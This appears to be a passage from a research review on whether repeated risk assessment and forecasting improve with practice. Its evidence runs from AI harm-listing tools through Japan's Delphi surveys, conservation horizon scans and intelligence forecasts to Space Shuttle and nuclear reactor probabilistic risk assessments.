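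These results suggest that people who add an "other" category to a risk assessment, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended, are likely to give it too low a probability because the causes that belong in it are the ones they have not thought of. A company that starts each assessment with last year's list may also underestimate the probability of causes missing from the list, as the people who saw the shortened tree did. But the experiments did not test whether people become better or worse at noticing gaps after using the same list for years.

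### Imagining that a plan has failed

In Klein's premortem, a team imagines a failure and explains why it happened, hoping to think of causes it had missed. Supporters of the method often cite *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) as evidence that people are 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened.

Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain an event, varying whether it was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave more reasons when they treated the event as certain, but setting it in the past made little difference. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not check whether any of them came true.

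In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others used alternatives such as listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. That could be useful if planners are overconfident, but the experiment did not show that the premortem group found the problems that would actually have occurred.

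### Near misses and risky choices

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat a near miss as a success. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. In different versions of the story, the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure through luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

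In further experiments, people who had learned about earlier near misses were more likely to choose a risky option than people who had not. Dillon and Tinsley argued that the near misses made the danger feel smaller. Taking more risk after many safe outcomes can be reasonable, but it is a mistake if people ignore the part that luck played.

Experience could make risk assessment worse in this way. However, the participants made decisions about imaginary missions, with no colleagues or investigators to challenge them and no reporting system.

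### Tools that help AI developers list harms

Since 2023, researchers have built tools to help AI developers think of harms before releasing a product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several of them. AHA! uses a language model to generate examples of how an AI system's failures might affect different people. Farsight shows developers incident reports related to the application they are building. It also lists possible uses, affected people and harms, which developers can edit.

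The evaluation of AHA! found that crowd workers and a language model together produced more varied examples of harms than either did alone. In the trial of Farsight, 42 people building AI prototypes got better at identifying harms without help after using the tool. This is evidence of learning, but only within a short study.

Later trials tested more specific prompts. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2026), Nahar, Yang and colleagues studied 29 practitioners, many of whom had little interest in responsible AI. Each first listed possible harms from their own project without help. The researchers then randomly gave them either ordinary AI-generated stories about harm or "sticky" stories, which were more concrete, severe and surprising. They also asked the practitioners to consider a different type of harm.

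| Result on the second task | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Minutes spent | 8.3 | 16.6 |

One participant who worked on code generation spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the sticky stories, the participant recognised that the system might work less well for code written by people who don't use English.

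People who read sticky stories spent twice as long on the task, so it is unclear whether the stories gave them new ideas or just made them think for longer. Either would be useful, but a company could get people to think for longer without the stories. Nahar and colleagues followed up two months later and received nine replies, too few to establish whether the effect lasted. They also counted categories from an existing list of harms, so we can learn little from their results about whether people thought of kinds of harm that no researcher had listed.

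### AI assistance for teams

For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people. Teams with and without an AI assistant considered the effects of either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Paid raters who worked in law or AI engineering then judged the teams' ideas.

For the chatbot, teams with AI assistance listed 242 benefits, risks and mitigations, while the other teams listed 163. But only 16 of the 79 additional ideas were risks. The raters considered the assisted teams' risks more plausible and severe, though no more novel. For kidney allocation, the assisted teams listed 46 risks and the others 42, and most ratings differed little.

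Each combination of product and assistance had only two or three workshops, so a few unusually good teams could have affected the results. The assistant used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Current models are much more capable, so they might help more with specialised products. One participant said that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions when time was short, and a better model may do less to solve that problem.

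Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used AI before the meeting instead. They had language models play different roles, such as parents, pharmacists and policy makers, and pass ideas to each other. The researchers then randomly assigned 11 teams (40 people) to start from either the models' list of risks or one written by AI practitioners.

Teams that started with the AI-generated list identified an average of 21.1 risks from a companion chatbot, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, but the teams with the list followed longer chains of events, asking what each consequence might lead to. These chains could reveal important indirect harms, but each extra step adds uncertainty, and the comparison did not measure how many of the extra risks were false alarms.

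An earlier part of the same study shows how hard novelty is to measure. The simulated parent received the highest novelty score for suggesting that people might rely too heavily on a chatbot and neglect their social lives, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had already documented this kind of harm. They also rated quality only for risks that matched something the practitioners had written, so any risk the AI found that no practitioner had considered would not have counted in that comparison.

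In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) asked people and a language model to judge which harms might plausibly result from biased hiring and disease-diagnosis systems in short fictional scenarios. This method can show where people see a danger, but it doesn't measure how accurate their warnings are.

### Tests over time

None of these trials tested whether people found more harms as they used a tool repeatedly over months or years, and none checked the harms people listed against later events. *RiskLens* came closest because it used records from two periods.

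RiskLens compares a new AI product with past incidents and recommends the most relevant ones. Tang and colleagues trained it on products and incidents recorded up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o, another AI model, rated its recommendation above a simpler system's for 128 of them (85%). This suggests that the method still worked for newer products. But GPT-4o rated only whether an old incident was relevant to a product, and the test did not check whether the product later caused a similar harm.

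The researchers also asked 21 people to rate their own risk assessment plans before and after using RiskLens. The ratings rose on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no comparison group, so the ratings could have risen because people spent more than an hour thinking about risk, or because they expected to improve.

After the researchers added 13 features suggested by participants' feedback, GPT-4o chose the new version over the simpler system in 91% of comparisons. It had chosen the original version in 86%. The researchers had also changed the criteria for judging the recommendations, so the two percentages do not show how much the tool improved from one round to the next.

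### Why the experiments leave out novel harms

Researchers can use random assignment to show that an hour of training or a vivid story changes what individuals and small teams do. It would be much harder to assign some companies to assess their risks every year for a decade and others not to. Over that time, staff would leave, managers would change the incentives, and the companies might release very different products. An effect seen clearly in a two-hour workshop could disappear, or it could grow if the organisation made the workshop's methods routine.

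Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Fischhoff and colleagues removed the branches themselves, so they could measure what people missed. That method can't test whether people anticipate harms that nobody yet knows about. To test that, researchers have to keep the original list and wait to see which harms occur. The first trials of AI harm-listing tools date from 2023, so even their oldest lists can be checked against only about three years of events.

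## Forecasts and horizon scans checked years later

### Japan's national Delphi surveys

About every five years since 1971, Japan's government has asked experts which technologies will arrive over the next 30 years, and when. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that Japan is the only country with an unbroken series of such surveys. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), where Yokoo worked, has run them since the 1992 survey.

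The surveys use the Delphi method, in which a group of experts answers the same questions at least twice. Specialists first write a list of topics, such as the development of an HIV vaccine. Respondents judge how important each topic is, whether it is feasible and in which year it will happen. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the group's answers and ask again. The median year becomes the forecast. The 1971 survey had 644 topics and the 1992 survey had 1,149.

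Years later, new panels of experts classify each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. A topic counts as partly realised if some of its contents have come true, or if it has come true from some points of view but not others. At the end of 2009, twelve panels reviewed the five surveys from 1971 to 1992 and judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly. They did not compare the forecast year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. A technology forecast for 1985 that arrived in 2005 could therefore still count as realised.

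The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* compares the five surveys 17 or 18 years after each was published.

| Survey | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics expected in the near term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
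| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

### Why fewer topics fully came true

The share of topics that came true at least partly was 64% for the 1971 survey and 68% for the 1992 survey, with a peak of 84% for 1977. The share that fully came true fell from 28% to 10%, so the experts' foresight could have worsened only in the sense that more of their successes were partial.

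Harder topics probably explain some of the fall. Yokoo found that topics experts expected to be realised soon were more likely to come true. Between 1982 and 1992, these near-term topics nearly disappeared from the list, and the share of topics fully realised halved from 20% to 10%. The change in topics could explain that whole drop if about 49% of near-term topics were fully realised, compared with 9% of the others. A loss of near-term topics cannot explain the earlier drop from 28% to 21%, because the 1977 survey had more of them than the 1971 one.

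The reasons panels gave for failed forecasts also changed. In the 1970s surveys, they fairly often blamed social problems or a lack of demand. With each later survey, they blamed technical problems for a larger share of the failures. Sometimes a rival technology made a forecast irrelevant. In 1992, for example, experts expected ISDN, an international digital telephone network, to reach almost every country by 2004, but other technology took its place.

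Scoring is a third possible explanation. Topics about the widespread use of a technology grew from 19% of the list in 1971 to 27% in 1992. The institute noted that these are difficult to judge because they depend on social conditions, so panels often called them partly realised. The panels also changed. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) reports that 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% of topics in the four surveys from 1971 to 1987 were at least partly realised. Its figure for the 1977 survey is 16 percentage points below the institute's. The age of the topics is unlikely to explain the gap, because Yokoo found that the share of unrealised topics hardly changes over time. Different judges or rules could therefore produce a difference almost as large as the whole fall in full realisation.

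The institute also saw a sign of improvement. The 1992 topics that fully came true were ones experts had rated as important, whereas many of the important topics from 1971 had not come true. The record offers little evidence that practice made the experts better, though it does not show that they got worse. A fairer test would have one panel judge similar topics from every survey by the same rule.

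Kurogi and Yokoo (2023) published NISTEP's next evaluation in *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then asked NISTEP's network of experts about the topics they could not settle. People with forecasting experience made the final decisions. They judged that about 70% of 1,596 topics had come true at least partly.

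Most of these topics came from the 1997 and 2001 surveys. The other 147 were topics from the 1992 survey that the 2009 panels had judged unrealised. The rate for the two newer surveys was between about 67% and 77%, depending on how many of the 1992 topics had since come true. That is close to the earlier results, but a combined rate cannot show whether the share of fully realised topics kept falling.

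### Forecasting the same thing again

Some topics came up in survey after survey, so they show more directly what experts learned from an earlier failed forecast. One was a treatment to stop cancer from spreading through the body. Where two dates appear below, the topic was on both the medicine and life science lists.

| Survey | Expected year of practical use | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
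| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | 2032 | 23 |

The forecasts always put the treatment at least 15 years away. This looks like a failure to learn, but it could be reasonable. If a breakthrough has a 4% chance of happening each year, the median wait is 17 years no matter how long people have already waited. At that rate, the chance of no breakthrough in the 32 years from 1977 to 2009 would be 27%. Yokoo chose this topic as an example of repeated postponement, so it is not typical of the whole list.

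Experts also expected some developments to come later than they did, especially in biology. In 1992, they expected 46 life-science developments to happen after 2010, but 29 had at least partly happened by the end of 2009. Yokoo warned that people may assume out of habit that advances in these fields take a long time.

### Agreement and accuracy

Seeing each other's answers makes experts agree more, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose five experts expect a technology to arrive in 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. After seeing each other's answers, they change their forecasts to 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032. If the technology arrives in 2030, their average error falls from 6 years to 1.2. If it arrives in 2016, their average error is 14 years both before and after, though they now seem much surer of the date.

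Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, measured this effect in a survey of 932 topics. In September 2014, 4,309 experts answered, and 1,933 of them answered again in October after seeing the results. They kept 85% of their forecasts of when a technology would become technically possible. When they changed one, they moved towards the most common answer about 70% of the time. Among people who answered both rounds, the range covering the middle half of the forecast dates narrowed for 40% to 50% of topics. The median date changed for only 20% to 30% of topics, usually to a later year.

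None of the forecast dates had arrived, so Yokoo and Koshiba could measure agreement but not accuracy. The only new evidence about the technology that people received in the second round was the opinions of others. Those opinions can be useful if the others know more, and Yokoo and Koshiba thought they might still help with uncertain emerging issues.

Averaging experts' forecasts can hide the people who are right. A few months before high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986, some respondents suggested that the breakthrough might come early, but the group's average did not reflect their views. In the survey published in 1997, experts expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists announced such a clone, Dolly the sheep, in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire.

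NISTEP learned from this weakness and based the main analysis of its 2014 survey on the first round, before people had moved towards the majority. This improves the method if the minority includes people with unusual insight, but it also keeps more wrong answers. In the early 2030s, the survey will be old enough for NISTEP to compare its results with those of earlier surveys at the same age.

### A conservation horizon scan after ten years

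A horizon scan is a systematic search for emerging issues that few people have recognised, so it is closer to a search for novel harms than a technology survey is. William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge and colleagues have run one for nature conservation every year since 2009. About 25 experts each suggest two to five issues. They score all the suggestions anonymously, investigate the highest-scoring ones, discuss them at a meeting and score them again. The researchers publish the top 15 in a journal article.

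In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues used scientific papers and news coverage to review what had become of the 15 issues from 2009.

| Effect after about ten years | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Not emerged | 3 |

The five issues with widespread effects included microplastic pollution. About three-quarters of the conservation organisations that researchers questioned in 2010 had not heard of it, so the scan drew attention to a real harm while it was still unfamiliar to many of those who would have to deal with it. The five also included synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. These are mainly opportunities, so the scan's record covers more than anticipating harm.

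Eleven of the 15 issues (73%) had at least moderate effects, but the review covered only issues on the scan's own list, so the scan's hit rate, meaning the share of all important issues it identified, is unknown. The hit rate would be 50% if the experts had missed another 11 issues of similar importance, and 25% if they had missed 33. To measure it, someone would have to list the most important conservation issues that emerged by 2019 without looking at the scan, then check how many the scan had included.

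The result also depends on what counts as emerging. Coverage in journals and newspapers reflects how much attention an issue gets as well as its effects, and the scan itself may have attracted some of that attention. Sutherland and several of the other reviewers had a stake in the scan's success, although they are very unlikely to have made up the growth of interest in microplastics.

A single review cannot show whether the organisers got better with practice, and later scans have been checked less rigorously. In the scan for 2026, the organisers looked back at the issues from 2016. According to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), they noted that some developments, including the use of AI in conservation, had come faster than expected. But they covered only selected issues, briefly, and gave no score to compare with the first scan's.

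The organisers do think they have learned what makes a good entry. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) reports their view, after ten years, that the most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Vague issues tend to be familiar already and hard to respond to. Specific entries are also easier to check later. The whole exercise costs no more than £9,000 a year, so even a modest hit rate could justify it.

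In 2020, before the Covid-19 pandemic, experts conducting a horizon scan in South Africa listed the risk of diseases that pass from animals to people. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* acknowledges that they failed to consider how such a pandemic might affect conservation itself. A generous scorer would count the entry as correct, but it would have given little help to anyone planning for the closure of wildlife parks. The paper proposes reviewing the issues about every five years to track what becomes of them, which would make a better test possible.

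### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Intelligence analysts also make forecasts year after year, often about threats such as wars. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In one, an analyst gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and experts from outside their division checked what had happened.

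The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 is perfect. Always stating the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' skill score was 69%. They were underconfident, meaning that they gave less extreme probabilities than their knowledge justified. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, which reduced the typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it may work less well on new ones. An organisation can only attempt such a correction if it keeps a record of its forecasts and their outcomes.

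Senior analysts, most of whom had more than four years' experience in the unit, did better than junior ones. Given one event that happened and one that did not, they would have rated the one that happened as more likely about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for juniors. This fits the idea that experience helps, unlike the results for returning volunteers in the forecasting tournament. But Mandel and Barnes compared two groups and did not test whether the same people improved. The better analysts may have been more likely to stay, and many had worked or travelled extensively in the regions they covered. The analysts also got no systematic feedback on their accuracy, so any learning must have come from elsewhere, such as colleagues, managers and the news.

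Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, thought that the forecasts might have been easy. Almost all (96%) covered less than a year, and more than half had nearly perfect scores. Experts rated each question's difficulty after the event, when an outcome can seem more predictable than it was. Mandel and Barnes (2017) returned to this objection in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which covers 3,622 forecasts. Analysts were just as skilful in the key judgements at the front of their reports as in the rest, which suggests that easy topics were not the main reason for their success. However, 1,609 forecasts were worded too imprecisely to score.

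Tetlock and Mellers also pointed out that the Brier score treats every error equally. An analyst whose only mistake was failing to foresee a world war would still have an excellent score. After such a failure, politicians may press an agency not to repeat it. The agency can respond by issuing more warnings, but as with tornado warnings, this lowers the threshold for warning without improving skill. Tetlock and Mellers argued that agencies need to score their forecasts and test new methods if they want to catch more threats without raising more false alarms.

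*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. They may have decades of practice and still not know whether they are improving.

### Forecasting a technology and forecasting its harms

These records mostly concern questions that somebody had already thought to ask. Japan's surveys are also limited as evidence about risk because their topics are mainly technologies that people hope to see. In 2014, experts rated each topic for its importance, its uncertainty, Japan's competitiveness, how far it would break with existing technology and how much ethical care it needed. They were not asked what harm it might cause. A high ethics rating could indicate that experts were worried, but it would not identify their concerns.

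Experts in 1971 expected a worldwide computer network for booking travel and hotels by 1980. Experts in 1992 expected members of the public to share virtual spaces over a network by 2005. Yokoo counts both forecasts as successes. Experts could make them without considering online fraud or harassment, because foreseeing harm also requires thinking about who will use a technology, what they will want and who might get hurt.

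NISTEP has tried to widen the surveys. Cuhls reports that the organisers of the 1997 survey asked its technical committees to consider social needs, including protection against computer crime. For the 2001 survey, experts from the social sciences and culture helped to identify future needs, one of which was safety and security. These changes could bring more harms to the committees' attention, but checking a topic about preventing computer crime still shows only whether a remedy arrived, not whether anyone foresaw the crime.

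The history of AI in the surveys shows how attention can follow fashion. Kishimoto and Tomizawa, in a 2025 Japanese conference paper, counted 13 topics that mentioned AI in 1987, 14 in 1992, one in 2005 and none in the survey published in 2010, just before a new boom in the technology. The number then rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Among these topics, preventing the spread of false information first appeared in 2019, when false information was already a familiar problem. Experts may have considered the danger earlier in topics that did not mention AI, which the search would have missed. But nothing in the count suggests that four decades of forecasting the technology led them to this harm early.

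Forecasts of technologies and harms also need different scoring, because people act to bring about the technologies and to prevent the harms. In 1972, after the first survey, Japanese ministries encouraged companies to invest in the fax machine, which helped the forecast come true. After the conservation scan flagged unregulated fishing in the central Arctic in 2016, countries made agreements that partly averted it. Scoring both by whether they came true would raise the score of the fax forecast and lower that of the fishing warning.

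## Formal risk assessments compared with what happened

Organisations write many of their risk assessments to get permission for something, such as building a road, launching a rocket or selling a drug. Researchers can audit these assessments by comparing the predictions with what happened. To learn whether practice helps, they also have to check whether later assessments predicted better than earlier ones, which few have done.

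### Environmental impact assessments

Before authorities approve a large project, they often require a prediction of how it will affect air, water, wildlife and neighbours. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, checked 865 such predictions from 28 British projects by visiting the sites, interviewing people and reading the records.

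| Result | Predictions | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to audit | 377 | 44% |

Of the predictions the researchers could check, 79% were accurate or nearly so. But accuracy across all 865 could be anywhere from 44% to 88%, depending on the ones they could not check. A prediction can be impossible to check because it is vague, such as "some disturbance to birds", or because nobody measured the effect afterwards. In both cases, the people who made it do not find out whether it was right. As with the conservation scan, the 79% is not a hit rate, because the audit did not count harms that the assessors never mentioned.

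According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements in an earlier Australian audit and reported in 1991 that their predictions were less than 50% accurate. That could mean that fewer than half were right, or that the predicted amounts were typically far from the measured ones. Neither audit shows whether later assessments were better than earlier ones. The difference between under 50% in 1991 and 79% in 2000 isn't good evidence of progress either, because the audits covered different countries and projects, and "nearly accurate" is a generous category.

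Auditors also need to know whether the developer built what it had promised. If a company predicts clean water because it plans to install a filter, but never installs it, the water may turn out dirty even though the prediction about filtered water was sound. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, therefore combined a prediction audit with a separate check on whether developers had met the conditions of their permits. The results were encouraging, but such work is rare. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that only a handful of studies have tried to verify predictions. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, argued that the lack of monitoring had made it much harder to develop better methods.

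### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Engineers who assess rockets and reactors can't wait for enough accidents to calculate a failure rate, so they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which builds up the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of a system's parts. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of NASA training slides (Boyer, 2017), illustrates the method with a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. The analyst draws an event tree, which branches on whether anyone detects the leak, whether they can isolate it, and whether the fuel damages electronics that the spacecraft needs to fly. Fault trees supply the probability of each branch. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results for the paths that end in the loss of the spacecraft.

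The result depends heavily on which connections between parts the analyst includes. Suppose a system fails only if two valves both fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

But one maintenance error could disable both valves. Boyer's example uses a standard figure of 4.7% for the share of failures that have such a common cause, which adds a second term:

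0.000001 + 0.047 × 0.001 = 0.000048

The risk is now 48 times higher, although neither valve has become less reliable. With three valves, a calculation that ignores common causes gives a risk of one in a billion. The simple correction again gives about 0.000047, which is 47,000 times higher, and a more detailed correction gives 0.000026. An analyst who overlooks a common cause can therefore make a much larger error than one who gets a valve's failure rate slightly wrong.

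### Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk

The Space Shuttle has an unusually long series of risk estimates for one machine. It first flew in 1981, and NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, along with their crews. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected the main estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a single flight in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The table adds two that the physicist Richard Feynman reported after investigating the Challenger accident.

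| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Consultants' engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Consultants using more data on past failures | About 1 in 35 |
| 1986 | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis similar to the 1995 one | 1 in 234 |
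| 2003–2010 | NASA's full PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, if the managers' estimate of the failure rate were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He compared their estimate with the record of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

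Feynman also showed how to estimate the risk from faults that nobody has found yet. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half and three in the second. Engineers had probably solved many of these problems, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the known faults that remained. Managers put the engine risk at 1 in 100,000. Feynman's method is a practical version of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category that starts from the rate of past surprises.

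Near the end of the programme, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest PRA, which drew on 30 years of flights, to recalculate the risk at important points since the first launch. By this estimate, the risk was about 1 in 12 on the first flight and barely improved over the first 25 flights. It fell significantly only after events such as the loss of Challenger and Columbia had exposed its main causes, and was about 1 in 90 by the end.

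NASA lost one Shuttle in its first 25 flights. If the chance of loss on each flight was 1 in 100,000, as managers believed, the probability of exactly one loss was only 0.025%. It was 20% under both the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the later reconstruction's estimate of 1 in 10. The flight record therefore discredits the managers' figure but can't show which of the other two was closer. The case for 1 in 10 rests on what NASA later learned about the hardware.

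If the reconstruction is roughly right, the estimates did not get steadily better. The 1983 figure of 1 in 35 understated the risk of the first flight by a factor of about three. The 1998 figure understated the risk by a factor of at least 2.6, because the reconstructed risk never fell below 1 in 90. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank because of a workplace safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the reconstructed risk rose by about 80%. A change can therefore make an estimate out of date even if nobody thinks it affects flight safety.

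### What the accidents added to the list

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the risk that a detailed PRA might have shown without the knowledge gained from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the actual risk was about five times that estimate. Two dangers accounted for most of the difference: a catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, and debris hitting the orbiter during ascent.

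Before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA knew that the rubber seals in the shuttle's rocket motors could fail in the cold and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. It underestimated the probability of both, largely because earlier flights had succeeded. A longer list of hazards would not have corrected that error.

After the Columbia accident, NASA revised its risk estimates as evidence came in. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues compared two versions of the assessment. In the earlier one, debris during ascent was the leading risk, at 1 in 250 per flight. That estimate fell to 1 in 840 after engineers reduced the loss of foam and crews gained ways to inspect and repair the heat shield or await rescue. Strikes by meteoroids and orbital debris became the leading risk. A cracked turbine wheel in a power unit entered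 the top ten because reviewers found that the old failure figures had no sound basis.

This is evidence that repeated assessment can improve a list of risks and their estimated probabilities. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts and other staff contributed to the PRA, and outside experts reviewed it. Its overall estimate of 1 in 85 was close to the record of two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. But analysts had updated the model with the Shuttle's own failures, so the agreement is not an independent test of how well the model predicts losses. That would require a forecast made before the losses.

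Other launch vehicles show the same pattern of learning from failure. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the total risk was initially about three times the risk from known causes for the early Atlas rocket, and about ten times for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya family. These totals roughly halved with every 40 flights, because engineers fixed each hidden fault once it appeared. The American Delta rocket started with little hidden risk. Its designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

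If rocket builders as a whole had learned to anticipate such faults, newer rockets should have failed less often in their early launches. Benjamin and colleagues listed the first five launches of 15 systems. The nine that first flew between 1957 and 1970 failed in 13 of 45 launches, or 29%. The six that came later failed in 8 of 30, or 27%. The sample is small, and some of the later rockets came from countries new to spaceflight, but these rates give no sign of a large improvement. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that assessments of new rockets have typically been too optimistic because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, as if testing and flight experience had already removed the early faults.

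One remedy is to add a margin for risks that analysts have missed, although, like the "other" category, it does not identify them. Benjamin and colleagues suggested a margin about as large as the known risk when engineers develop a new system from familiar technology without much time pressure. The margin could be up to nine times the known risk when an organisation builds a novel system in a great hurry.

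### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. The task was large because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975 and was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Rasmussen's team concluded that the risks to the public were comparatively small and estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

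Less than four years later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The President's Commission on the accident found that a relief valve had opened as it should when the pressure rose, but had then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators did not recognise the condition of the plant, and their training had not prepared them for it. The commission thought their errors turned a minor incident into a serious accident.

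The Reactor Safety Study considered the possibility of a core not receiving emergency cooling water. But its estimate of how likely this was did not account for inadequate instruments in the control room, which Benjamin and colleagues considered the main reason the incident led to a meltdown. The study therefore anticipated the kind of harm but missed an important cause. An engineer could have fixed the control-room indicator cheaply if the analysis had identified the problem.

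By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents that melted at least one core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate the study estimated. If the study's estimate had been correct for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. Counting the three meltdowns at Fukushima separately would raise the observed rate to about one per 3,000 reactor-years.

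Benjamin and colleagues also noted that the first two accidents occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, which implies a rate ten times the study's. But stopping the count soon after an accident inflates the rate, so the fourfold figure is fairer. Even that figure is unfair to the study in one way, because the study covered American reactors and two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

Benjamin and colleagues attributed only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already understood. On that classification, known risks caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 study's estimate. That would mean the study estimated the dangers it listed fairly well but left others out, as its critics had warned. However, one accident is very little evidence that its estimates were good, and some experts would classify Fukushima differently. The comparison also tests only one assessment,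 so it can't show whether later reactor PRAs were better.

### Different teams assessing the same chemical plant

European law requires companies that store or process dangerous substances to give the authorities a risk analysis. Major accidents at any one plant are rare, so regulators seldom find out which analyses were accurate. But they can ask several teams to assess the same plant and see how much the answers differ. If one team puts the chance of a toxic release at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100,000, at least one is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

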